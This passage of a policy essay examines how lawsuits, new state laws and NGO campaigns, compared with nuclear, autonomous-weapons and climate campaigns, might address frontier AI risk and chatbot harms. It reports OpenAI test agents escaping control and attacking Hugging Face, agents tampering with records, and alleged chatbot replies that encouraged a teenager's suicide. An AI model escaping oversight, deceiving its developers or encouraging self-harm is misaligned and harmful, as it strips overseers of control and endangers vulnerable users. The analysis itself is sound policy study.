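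Product liability fits loss of control poorly. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in OpenAI's own test, so the damage did not come from a product OpenAI had sold. Product liability also generally excludes purely financial losses. If people died in an AI-assisted attack, the developer could argue that the attackers' crime caused the deaths, rather than any defect in its model. *How to Count AIs* adds that AI agents can copy themselves, split and merge, so a court may struggle to decide which AI caused an injury.

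Legal scholars have called for changes to liability law. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, proposes three that would make companies liable for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, also finds fundamental gaps in liability, especially for model developers.

Public nuisance is more promising. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something the whole community shares, such as its health or safety. A government can sue without finding an injured person, and a court can order the defendant to remove the danger. For example, local governments in California sued companies that had promoted lead paint for homes, and the courts ordered the companies to pay for removing it. A frontier developer that lost such a case might have to secure its tests or stop running them.

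However, lead paint had already poisoned many children, and some courts interpret nuisance law narrowly. In 2021, Oklahoma's supreme court overturned a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, ruling that nuisance law did not cover the marketing and sale of a lawful product.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents. The allegations appear in the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*:

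- OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous and tested them in an environment with exploitable flaws.
- In the weeks before the attack, which lasted about two and a half days, it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped.
- It had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control.
- It obstructed the state's investigation, although it admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

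California alleges that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, in part by making misleading promises about safety. It also alleges that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance. The state fears that rogue agents could interfere with power grids and hospital systems, according to Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*. Bonta compared AI to cars and toys and said companies must not "build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards".

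California wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices, pay civil penalties, and give up any profits from the practices the state calls risky, as Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified, and that it had strengthened its safeguards since July. A week after filing the suit, Attorney General Bonta was still explaining it to the public, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), and no court had ruled on the claims.

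California could act before anyone was physically hurt, but it needed events that had already happened, namely the break-ins and OpenAI's promises. Without them, Bonta would have had only a forecast, and courts have traditionally blocked a nuisance in advance only when harm is very likely. Carlsmith's original estimate of a 5% chance of catastrophe would probably be too low, however terrible the outcome.

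The deception claim may be easier to prove, but winning on it alone would do little for campaigners, because companies could respond by promising less. A ruling that unsafe testing is itself a public nuisance would put pressure on every frontier developer in the state.

### NGOs and other plaintiffs

Four days before California sued, four nonprofits asked the same court for much more than California did. They sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, seeking to freeze development of the most advanced models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). One of the four was Public Citizen, the consumer group that Ralph Nader founded in 1971. A lawsuit takes staff and money, so Public Citizen has done far more than sign a statement.

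The nonprofits call five practices unlawful, including developing superintelligence and releasing systems that can escape their developers' control. They cite the break-ins and also rely heavily on the companies' own statements, such as Dario Amodei's estimate of about a 25% chance that the future of AI will go "really, really badly".

The nonprofits have a better chance of being heard in state court than in federal court. A private plaintiff can sue under California's Unfair Competition Law only after losing money or property, but in 2023 the state's supreme court ruled that an organization can meet this test by diverting staff time to counter a practice that threatens its mission. Winning will be harder, because no statute bans the development of superintelligence and a judge would have to find a ban in general rules about business practices and nuisance.

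In June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI over present harms, alleging that the company marketed ChatGPT to the public, including children, while concealing serious risks, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. In September, the state asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Bot Mutiny reported that the request was still pending in mid-November. If the judge grants it, a case about a chatbot already in use will restrict future frontier models.

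Existing law can also obstruct a slowdown. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) describes a suit alleging that the companies illegally coordinated to slow AI development and so made their customers' subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs say they do not object to companies asking the government for regulation. The threat of such suits gives campaigners another reason to demand a law, since a voluntary agreement between companies could be illegal.

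### What the new state laws require

Three states have passed laws aimed specifically at frontier AI. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describe the two newer laws.

| Law | Takes effect | Main requirements for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and protect whistleblowers |
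| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

SB 53 covers both loss of control and catastrophic misuse. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model might give expert help with a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's control. Large developers must publish plans for managing these risks and follow them. They may not make materially false statements about the risks.

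These duties give NGOs something to document before anyone is hurt. A researcher can compare a company's published plan with what it did and look for a skipped test, a late report or a false statement. The evidence comes from documents and employees' testimony, so the researcher does not need injured witnesses, whom Krause found human rights groups look for.

SB 53 has gaps, though. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if the agents' tampering with records met that second test. Incident reports are also exempt from California's public records law, and the state will publish only anonymized summaries.

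Companies write their own plans, so a vague plan is hard to break. Only the attorney general can sue for a violation, and the maximum penalty is $1 million, at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company large enough to face these duties. An NGO that finds a breach can publish it and press the attorney general to act. Outsiders cannot inspect a company's computers, so Illinois's audits could help, but only if the findings become public.

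The European Union's AI Act also requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. The EU's AI Office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins, but legal experts dispute whether the act applies to them, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of a Euronews report.

### Scoring the legal frame

The question for this trait is whether a rule already in force condemns the conduct.

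| Kind of harm | Score | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Partly | General duties apply by analogy, and some states regulate safety plans, but no rule plainly forbids building a system that might escape control |
| Catastrophic misuse | Partly | The law plainly condemns the attack, but not the release of a model that helps the attackers |
| Present harms | Yes, for the best cases | Product liability and consumer protection law already cover companies that sell dangerous products |

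Loss of control scores better on this trait than on bodily harm, mainly because the new state laws and the duty to prevent foreseeable threats do not always require a victim. However, the state laws mostly let campaigners prove that a company broke its own safety plan or misled the public, which does not establish that the company had no right to build the model.

**Catastrophic misuse** has the stronger legal foundation of the two catastrophic risks. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons, and a 2004 UN Security Council resolution requires every country to stop private groups from acquiring them. Campaigners could argue that a government breaks this commitment if it lets a company release a model that people can use to learn how to make such weapons. Campaigners against chemical weapons similarly drew on the older ban on poison.

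## Nuclear weapons, autonomous weapons and climate change as earlier poor fits

Like frontier AI risk, the issues of nuclear weapons, autonomous weapons and climate change at first lacked some of the traits that advocacy NGOs favor. Campaigners tried reframing all three, and established NGOs joined each cause. Governments were harder to win over, especially those that valued the technology most.

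### Nuclear weapons and the humanitarian argument

The atomic bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945 killed well over 100,000 people, and later nuclear tests exposed communities from Kazakhstan to the Pacific islands to radiation. The causal chain from explosion to injury is short.

Nuclear weapons had a weaker culprit and a weaker legal frame. The nine governments that have them can offer a respectable defense, deterrence, which holds that the threat of retaliation prevents war and so saves lives. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their weapons for the time being. In 1996 the International Court of Justice could not decide whether using nuclear weapons would be unlawful if a country's survival were at stake.

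In 2006, a doctors' group called International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW) called for a new campaign, and the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) began the next year. According to Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen, ICAN first used traditional slogans such as "Peace Not War" and argued that deterrence was unreliable. In 2010 it began presenting nuclear weapons as a humanitarian problem. Campaigners collected testimony and medical reports from survivors of the Hiroshima and Nagasaki bombings, and health experts' data on the long-term effects of radiation.

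The humanitarian argument shifted the debate from deterrence, which is about whether anyone will use nuclear weapons, to what happens to people if one explodes, in war or by accident. Governments that own the weapons can claim to know most about deterrence. Countries without them have a stake in the consequences because fallout and crop failures would cross their borders.

Survivors still make much of the case against nuclear weapons. Setsuko Thurlow was 13 and in Hiroshima when the bomb fell. In November 2026 she told diplomats in New York how her sister and her sister's four-year-old child had begged for water until they died, according to allAfrica (2026). A few days later Kati Juva, the co-president of IPPNW, spoke for the organization as a physician and former neurologist (IPPNW, 2026).

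The new organizations may have brought the new frame to the campaign, rather than joining because of it. When the treaty banning cluster munitions came into force in August 2010, many experienced campaigners became available, and groups such as Norwegian People's Aid and PAX moved into ICAN's leadership. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen argue that these groups brought the humanitarian frame with them because it suited their expertise. If so, advocates for action on frontier AI may need to recruit experienced campaigners before they settle on a message.

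In July 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans developing, possessing, using or threatening to use the weapons. By November 2026 it had 75 members, and another 26 countries had signed it. No nuclear-armed country or NATO member has joined.

Members of the nuclear ban treaty held their first review conference from November 30 to December 4, 2026. They rejected "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence", as Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026) reported. They also agreed on a way to help victims of nuclear use and testing but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026).

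The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026 and was not replaced, so those arsenals have no binding limits for the first time since 1972. The president of the UN General Assembly told the conference that the world's stockpile of more than 12,000 warheads would probably grow.

The humanitarian campaign therefore supplied the missing legal frame, but only for countries that had no nuclear weapons to give up. Its supporters hope the treaty will gradually make the weapons shameful. The landmine treaty had some similar effect on countries outside it, but nuclear-armed governments have so far moved the other way.

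### Autonomous weapons, a campaign without victims

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. When NGOs launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in April 2013, they could not point to anyone such a weapon had killed. The cause was also hard to explain simply, no government was sponsoring it, and the same NGOs were already campaigning on nuclear and explosive weapons. Some humanitarian experts thought robots might spare civilians by making fewer mistakes than soldiers. For these reasons, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen treat the launch as a puzzle for theories based on issue traits.

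The campaign, formed by ten NGOs, still grew to 64 member organizations by late 2017, according to *Will Killer Robots Be Banned?* (Horowitz and Macdonald, 2017). Membership reached 160 in May 2020 and later passed 270 organizations in more than 70 countries, according to CIVICUS Lens' *Killer robots*.

Membership figures, like signatures, overstate how far NGOs have adopted an issue. Human Rights Watch, however, has provided staff and leadership for the campaign from the beginning. In November 2026 it was still pressing for a treaty, and warned in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that inaction would leave civilians "dangerously exposed".

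A major NGO took up autonomous weapons even though the weapons had no victims, but the campaign had two advantages that frontier AI lacks. The organizations involved already worked mainly on armies that kill civilians, and several of the campaign's leaders had worked together against landmines.

Campaigners first based their case against autonomous weapons on the laws of war. They said a machine could not reliably tell a civilian from a soldier, or judge whether an attack would kill too many civilians for the military advantage it offered. They also argued that letting a machine decide to kill someone violates human dignity by treating the person as an object.

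### Why the landmine model fitted badly

Rosert and Sauer (2020), in *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, argued that the campaign had copied the landmine campaign too closely. They compared autonomous weapons with landmines and with blinding lasers, which governments banned in 1995, and found several differences:

- **No characteristic injury.** Landmines tear off limbs and lasers destroy eyes. An autonomous weapon might fire an ordinary bullet or missile, so its victims' wounds would look like anyone else's.
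- **No distinct object to ban.** Autonomy is a function that armies can add to almost any weapon. From the outside, an autonomous drone may look the same as one that a person is steering.
- **A legal argument that could expire.** Better sensors and software might one day distinguish civilians from soldiers as well as people do.
- **A name that cut both ways.** "Killer robots" attracted attention, but it also sounded like science fiction and helped opponents call the debate premature.

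Rosert and Sauer recommended that the campaign rely more on the argument from human dignity, since a more accurate machine would still be deciding to kill. They also wanted it to demand a legal duty to keep weapons under human control, which would avoid the need to define a banned category.

Much of this applies to frontier AI. Loss of control causes no typical injury, and no obvious line separates a safe model from a dangerous one. The claim that engineers cannot control their models may also become outdated, at least for some models. A duty to demonstrate control before training or releasing a model would still make sense after the technology improved.

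Horowitz and Macdonald raised a different objection, about governments' interests more than the campaign's message. By the 1990s, they noted, most major armies could do without landmines because newer technology did the same job. Autonomous weapons promise faster reactions and can keep working when an enemy jams radio links. A government is less willing to give up a weapon that may decide a future war. Frontier AI is even more attractive to governments because they want it for economic growth as well as defense.

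Blinding lasers are a useful comparison because governments banned them before armies had used them widely. Discussions in the 1970s made no progress while diplomats classed lasers as futuristic weapons. Later campaigners concentrated on blindness, an injury that people already feared and could easily imagine. Between 1989 and 1991, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) held four meetings of medical, legal and technical experts and made little use of public pressure. The United States first opposed a ban, then supported one but insisted that it cover only weapons designed to blind people permanently.

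Like blindness, a pandemic is already familiar, which helps campaigners against catastrophic misuse but not those against loss of control.

### Digital dehumanisation and the stalled talks

The campaign, now called Stop Killer Robots, has since broadened its argument and lists race, gender and "digital dehumanisation" among its issues. The last term means reducing people to data that machines then use to make decisions that harm them. The idea connects weapons to technologies that police and border guards already use, such as facial recognition, and makes the subject relevant to organizations that do not work on war.

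Campaigners can also point to victims of recent wars. CIVICUS Lens reports that the Israeli military used a system called Lavender in Gaza to help generate target lists of up to 37,000 people. Israeli intelligence officials acknowledged an error rate of around 10%. However, Lavender recommended targets and people carried out the attacks, so it does not meet the usual definition of an autonomous weapon. A treaty banning only fully autonomous weapons might not cover it.

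In December 2024, the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to three. More than 120 countries support a proposal to ban the most dangerous systems, including those that target people directly, and to regulate the rest.

But the main negotiations on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where a single country can block a decision. On November 21, 2026, the convention's 128 members failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty because the United States, Russia and other military powers opposed it. They instead gave a group of government experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft a text, as Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* reported. Governments will decide later whether the text should be binding.

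The Swiss diplomat who chaired the conference called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC (2026) said it regretted the outcome. The campaign counted 98 countries that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one.

Rosert and Sauer predicted that the campaign's strategy was unlikely to produce a treaty, and so far they have been right. This does not prove that the message was the problem, since the campaign now puts more weight on human control and dignity, much as they recommended, and still has no treaty. Russia says existing law is sufficient and the United States prefers voluntary rules, and under a consensus rule their objections are enough to block a treaty. Rosert and Sauer also suggested majority voting, which the convention permits in theory, but members have kept the tradition of consensus.

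### Climate change and the science of attribution

Climate change has victims now, but for a long time campaigners could not identify them, because heat waves and floods killed people before the industrial era too. Scientists could say only that such events were becoming more common. The culprit was also unclear, because billions of people burn fossil fuels and every country produces emissions.

Event attribution, a branch of climate science, shortened the causal chain. Researchers use climate models and weather records to estimate how likely an extreme event is in the world as it is and in a world without human emissions. If a heat wave has a 1% chance of occurring in any year without emissions and a 5% chance with them, warming has made it five times as likely and accounts for 80% of the risk (1 − 1/5).

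In 2004 the climate scientist Peter Stott and two colleagues published one of the first such studies. They found that human influence had very likely at least doubled the risk of a heat wave like the one that killed tens of thousands of people in Europe in 2003.

Scientists have since quantified parts of the causal chain from emitters to victims. Richard Heede traced 63% of industrial carbon dioxide and methane emissions between 1751 and 2010 to 90 producers of fossil fuels and cement. In July 2025, researchers in London estimated that climate change had caused about 1,500 of 2,300 heat deaths in twelve European cities over ten days. Christopher Callahan and Justin Mankin connected a single producer to harm in 2025, estimating that emissions linked to the oil company Chevron had caused at least $791 billion in losses from extreme heat between 1991 and 2020.

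These methods still do not identify which 1,500 of the 2,300 people would have survived in a cooler world. Campaigners have therefore looked for named claimants who can take a government or company to court.

In 2015, Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer and mountain guide who lives below a glacial lake, sued the German energy company RWE with support from the NGO Germanwatch. He asked RWE to pay about 0.5% of the cost of protecting his town from a flood, because the company had produced roughly that share of industrial emissions.

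A German appeals court rejected his claim in May 2025. It accepted that a large emitter could in principle be liable for climate damage on the other side of the world. But its experts put the chance of a flood reaching his house in the next 30 years at about 1%, which the judges considered too low. The case is a close legal parallel to frontier AI because he was suing over harm that had not happened yet. The ruling is mixed news for AI campaigners because the court accepted the long causal chain but still rejected the claim over the low probability.

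A group of older Swiss women had more success. Older women are especially likely to die in heat waves, and with Greenpeace's support the group argued that Switzerland was failing to protect them. In April 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Switzerland had violated their association's right to respect for private and family life. Four women had also brought claims in their own names, which gave the case its public appeal, but the court rejected those claims because the women had not shown that warming affected them severely enough to count as victims.

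The broadest ruling began with law students in the Pacific islands, who persuaded the government of Vanuatu to seek an opinion from the International Court of Justice. In July 2025 the court advised unanimously that countries have a legal duty to prevent significant harm to the climate, and that this duty includes regulating private companies. A country that breaches it may have to pay compensation if someone can show a sufficiently direct causal link between the breach and the harm. The court added that a country can be responsible even if many others contributed to the harm.

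Human rights organizations have joined environmental groups in working on climate change. In 2021, for example, Amnesty International published a long report on what governments and companies must do about it to respect human rights. Victims, a traceable cause and a legal argument made climate change much easier for human rights organizations to fit into their work, but worsening disasters and a worldwide youth movement also increased the pressure to act.

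Governments have responded unevenly. The Swiss parliament voted in June 2024 to tell the European court that the country was already doing enough. The International Court of Justice's opinion is not binding. The United States left the Paris climate agreement for a second time in January 2026.

### Comparing the earlier causes with frontier AI

The table lists scores on the four test questions for the two catastrophic AI risks and for each earlier cause as it stood before campaigners changed their approach.

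| Trait | Nuclear weapons, 2007 | Autonomous weapons, 2013 | Climate change, before event attribution | Loss of control | Catastrophic misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bodily harm to identifiable vulnerable people | Yes | No | Partly | No | No |
| Short causal chain | Yes | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Clear culprit | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| Existing legal frame | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |

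Autonomous weapons are the closest precedent for frontier AI risk. Catastrophic misuse has the same scores that autonomous weapons had in 2013, and loss of control scores lower than they did only on the causal chain.

Reframing did not create victims for any of these causes. Nuclear campaigners drew attention to people who had suffered decades earlier, and climate campaigners found claimants among people already at risk. Only the campaign against autonomous weapons began without victims. It won over major NGOs and most of the world's governments, but after more than thirteen years there is still no treaty. We cannot tell from one case whether having victims would have led to a treaty. It might not have, since survivors' testimony has not persuaded any nuclear-armed government to join the treaty banning nuclear weapons.

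Climate scientists can trace the causal chain from emissions to harm by comparing simulated worlds with and without those emissions, because they understand the physics and have long weather records. Researchers can do something similar for catastrophic misuse of AI. They give one group of volunteers an AI model and another group only the internet, then compare how well each performs tasks relevant to making a biological weapon. They use the difference to estimate how much the model adds to the danger. No such experiment exists for the later steps of a loss-of-control catastrophe. Climate lawyers could also rely on reports that nearly all governments had approved, whereas AI experts still disagree about the basic size of the risk.

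**Culprit.** AI campaigners don't need a study like Heede's to find out which companies matter. The climate rulings may help them answer the argument that one company or country can't be blamed while its rivals carry on. In 2019 the Dutch supreme court ordered the Netherlands to cut its emissions faster even though the country produces a tiny share of the world's total. But the rulings concern responsibility for harm, so they don't address the worry that a less careful rival would take the lead.

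Most of the world's countries adopted the nuclear ban treaty without the nuclear-armed states it was meant to restrain. A frontier AI treaty without the United States and China would leave out the countries where most leading developers work. It might still affect those developers if its members refused to buy or host models that broke the rules. This kind of pressure hardly exists for nuclear weapons because nobody sells them openly.

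The slow pace of these campaigns may be a bigger problem than their results, because frontier AI developers release more capable models every few months. ICAN needed ten years to get a treaty, and the talks on autonomous weapons will not produce a draft before 2028, fifteen years after the campaign against them began.

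## Campaigning on present AI harms: what it gains and which demands it supports

The campaign over chatbots and young people's suicides has moved much faster than the campaigns for weapons treaties. The first parent sued in October 2024. Within two years, California had a law on companion chatbots, one chatbot company had settled with many families, and nine states had sued OpenAI, in part over harm to children. People who worry about an AI catastrophe would like to benefit from that progress, but a rule that protects teenagers from a chatbot may do nothing about a model that escapes its developer's control.

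### Substitution, bridging and bundling

Campaigners can use present AI harms in three ways. They can campaign on them instead of catastrophic risk (substitution), use them as evidence of the larger danger (bridging), or list both under one demand (bundling).

| Kind of reframing | Example | Traits it supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | An NGO demands age checks for chatbots and never mentions superintelligence | All four in the best cases, but only for the present harm |
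| Bridging | An NGO argues that a company which failed to make a chatbot safe cannot safely build something far more powerful | A clearer culprit, and evidence for the early links of the causal chain |
| Bundling | An NGO asks for child protection, job protection and a ban on superintelligence in one statement | All four for some items on the list, and none that carry over to the others |

An NGO may have good reasons to campaign on present harms instead of loss of control, since the deaths matter even if people learn nothing from them about future AI. But such a campaign doesn't give loss of control any more of the traits that NGOs favor in an issue. It helps with that larger danger only if the resulting law also covers frontier models, or if the NGO later applies its new expertise to them.

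Bridging, which argues from a present harm to frontier risk, lets campaigners point to an identifiable victim, though that person suffered a different harm from the one the campaign warns about. It also adds a step to the argument, because listeners have to accept that one failure makes the other more likely. Bundling, which puts demands about both in one statement, avoids that step. It mainly brings allies, since an organization can sign because it supports one demand and accept the rest.

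### Garcia and Raine

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app on which users talk to invented characters. That October she sued the company, its two founders, Google, and Google's parent company. The defendants argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred all her claims, and that the app was not a product.

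In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead. Moen (2026) explains in *ai chatbot lawsuits* that Conway treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, such as missing age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. Conway also wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech.

The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before the case went any further. Garcia permanently withdrew the suit in October as part of a wider settlement with many families. The court record does not include the terms. Character.AI, which investors had once valued at a billion dollars, declared bankruptcy the same week (Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*).

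Matthew and Maria Raine brought the first such suit against OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Their son Adam, who was 16, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died the following April. In Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, the parents allege that the chatbot became his closest confidant, validated his suicidal thoughts, helped him plan and discouraged him from telling his family. By April he was having more than 300 chats a day.

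The parents also blame specific decisions by OpenAI. They allege that five days before launching GPT-4o in May 2024, the company replaced a rule to refuse conversations about self-harm with an instruction to stay in them. They say it then removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content in February 2025. OpenAI denied responsibility in a November 2025 filing, arguing that Adam had misused the product, that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it.

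### Testimony, new laws and the cases in late 2026

In September 2025 Garcia, Matthew Raine and a Texas mother who did not give her name testified before a US Senate subcommittee. The next month a Republican and a Democratic senator introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors.

California moved faster, and in October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243, a law on companion chatbots for which Garcia had campaigned. The law requires operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind children every three hours that they are talking to a machine, and it lets injured people sue. Newsom vetoed a stricter bill the same day because he thought it might keep children from using such chatbots at all.

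Lawyers filed seven more cases against OpenAI in November 2025, on behalf of six adults and a 17-year-old; four of the seven had died by suicide (Fortune, 2025). By December 1, 2026, San Francisco judge Ethan Schulman was overseeing 33 coordinated suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Much in these cases depends on whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would put it outside product liability law.

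State governments have mostly relied on consumer protection law. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on October 14. Seven of those eight have Republican attorneys general (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). They mainly allege that OpenAI told parents and the public its products were safe when they were harmful.

Families and states have won settlements, a law and a great deal of attention, but Moen found that, as of October 25, no court had held any chatbot company liable for a death or an injury.

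### How the chatbot cases meet the four traits

These cases clearly involve bodily harm to a vulnerable victim. Adam Raine was a high school student who loved basketball and wanted to become a doctor. The cases are also unusually well documented, because the conversations survive with dates and times. A human rights researcher, who normally has to compare witnesses' memories, can read exactly what the victim read.

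The causal chain fits in a sentence. A company offered a chatbot to teenagers, a boy confided in it, its replies encouraged him, and he died. OpenAI disputes that the replies led to the death, and lawyers have looked for cases that make this link harder to dispute. Tech Justice Law (2026), an NGO that sues technology companies, describes Mathias Habib of Lebanon as a healthy 15-year-old with no history of mental health problems, and says a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death in April 2026. This is the family's side of the case, and OpenAI may contest it. Even so, it shows why one well-chosen case can help a campaign more than many doubtful ones.

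The Raines have a clear culprit in OpenAI, which alone built the product and wrote its instructions, whereas the soldier who laid an old landmine may be unknown. They also name OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant, accusing him of speeding up the launch of GPT-4o and bypassing safety procedures.

For a legal frame, the parents rely on product liability, negligence, wrongful death and California's Unfair Competition Law, all of which predate chatbots. A ruling that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product would weaken the product liability claims but not most of the others.

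NGOs have responded as the traits would predict. Tech Justice Law and its partners had filed a dozen complaints against OpenAI in California before they added four more in October 2026 (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They have fully adopted an issue, but that issue is harm from chatbots rather than frontier AI risk.

### Which demands a chatbot death supports

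One way to test a demand is to ask whether it would have protected the person whose death campaigners cite. Three demands differ widely on this test.

| Demand | What a chatbot death contributes | What campaigners must still show |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and liability rules for chatbots | Direct evidence of the harm the rules address | That the rules work and do not shut out people the product helps |
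| Mandatory incident reporting | Evidence that companies can know of danger before the public does | That reports should cover near misses and models not yet on sale |
| A halt to frontier training | Evidence of haste and weak testing at a leading company | That more capable models could cause a catastrophe, and that milder rules would not prevent it |

#### Safety and liability rules for chatbots

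Demands for rules that might have prevented a known harm need almost no extra argument. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that the Raines asked for age verification, parental controls and an automatic end to conversations about methods of suicide or self-harm. If such rules had been in force and had worked, Adam might have lived.

Some of this affects frontier models, because ChatGPT runs on them. A company that must pay for deaths its chatbot causes will test each new model more carefully before selling it. But it can meet all of the Raines' requests by changing the product that teenagers see, while still training more powerful models as before.

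#### Incident reporting

Families are usually the last to learn what happened. Mathias Habib's father waited three months for information while the Lebanese police examined his son's devices. Adam Raine's parents allege that OpenAI's systems tracked his decline but did not stop it. If companies had to report such cases, a regulator might notice a pattern after the first few deaths and warn other parents.

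Neither SB 53, California's frontier AI law, nor SB 243, its companion chatbot law, requires a company to tell the state promptly that one of its users has died. A single suicide would not normally count as a critical safety incident under SB 53. SB 243 requires chatbot operators to report each year, from July 2027, how often they referred users to crisis services.

A mass shooting at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on February 10, 2026, has made the argument for reporting more urgent and more complicated. OpenAI had earlier flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning", according to a lawsuit described by Michigan Public (2026). The company has acknowledged that it did not alert the police, and Altman apologized publicly, according to the families' law firm, Edelson PC (2026). Plaintiffs in later suits allege that public relations officials overrode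 safety staff who wanted to refer the account to the authorities. OpenAI disputes this, OPB reported in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026).

Campaigners who cite Tumbler Ridge have to be clear about whether they want companies to tell the police about dangerous users or to tell a regulator about dangerous systems. Human rights groups may well oppose the first duty, since companies would have to monitor private conversations and pass some of them to the state. The second would require companies to report on themselves.

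Reporting to a regulator also applies to loss of control better than chatbot rules do. The same office could receive reports of a suicide, a break-in during a test and a model that deceived its engineers. Chatbot deaths alone would justify only reports of injuries, which would leave out the attack on Hugging Face because it injured nobody. To include such incidents, campaigners need a second argument. They can borrow one from aviation, where pilots and airlines report near misses because a near collision can expose the same fault as a crash.

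#### A halt to frontier training

Civil society groups called for a moratorium on frontier AI in September 2026. To get from a chatbot death to a halt of this kind, campaigners have to establish five things:

1. A company released a chatbot that contributed to a teenager's death.
2. It skimped on safety because it was racing a competitor.
3. The same companies are racing to build far more capable models.
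4. A failure in those models could kill a very large number of people.
5. Better testing, reporting and liability would not prevent such a failure in time.

A chatbot death is evidence for the first two points and makes the third more worrying. It is not evidence for the fourth or fifth, on which experts disagree. A listener can be furious about Adam Raine's death and conclude that OpenAI should test its models for six months instead of a week.

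A halt also would not reliably have protected the victim. If companies stopped training new models tomorrow, teenagers could still talk to the existing ones. The Raines blame a model that OpenAI launched in a hurry, and a halt in early 2024 would have prevented that launch. But they also blame changes to ChatGPT's instructions, which a company can make without training a new model.

Florida is trying to bridge this gap by asking a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. This condition on training is easier to connect to a chatbot death than a complete halt would be. A state can argue that a company that misjudged its last product should let someone else check the next one.

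### The Pro-Human AI Declaration as a bundle

Campaigners who bundle demands can ask for both protections from chatbots and a ban on superintelligence, so they don't need to argue that a chatbot death justifies the ban. The best example is *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). The Future of Life Institute, an NGO that has worked on extreme risks since 2014, launched it in March 2026 after a coalition met in New Orleans to agree on the text. The declaration contains 33 principles under five headings.

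One principle would prohibit developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". Others would require an off-switch for powerful systems and ban designs that let AI copy itself or resist shutdown. Separate principles on children and families would bar companies from exploiting children through emotional attachment. They would also require chatbots, "like drugs", to undergo testing before release for effects such as increased suicidal thoughts.

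The drafters mostly keep these subjects separate but combine them in a few places. One principle would make executives criminally liable both for prohibited systems aimed at children and for systems that cause catastrophic harm. Another, on "failure transparency", would make it possible to find out why an AI system caused harm of any kind and who was responsible.

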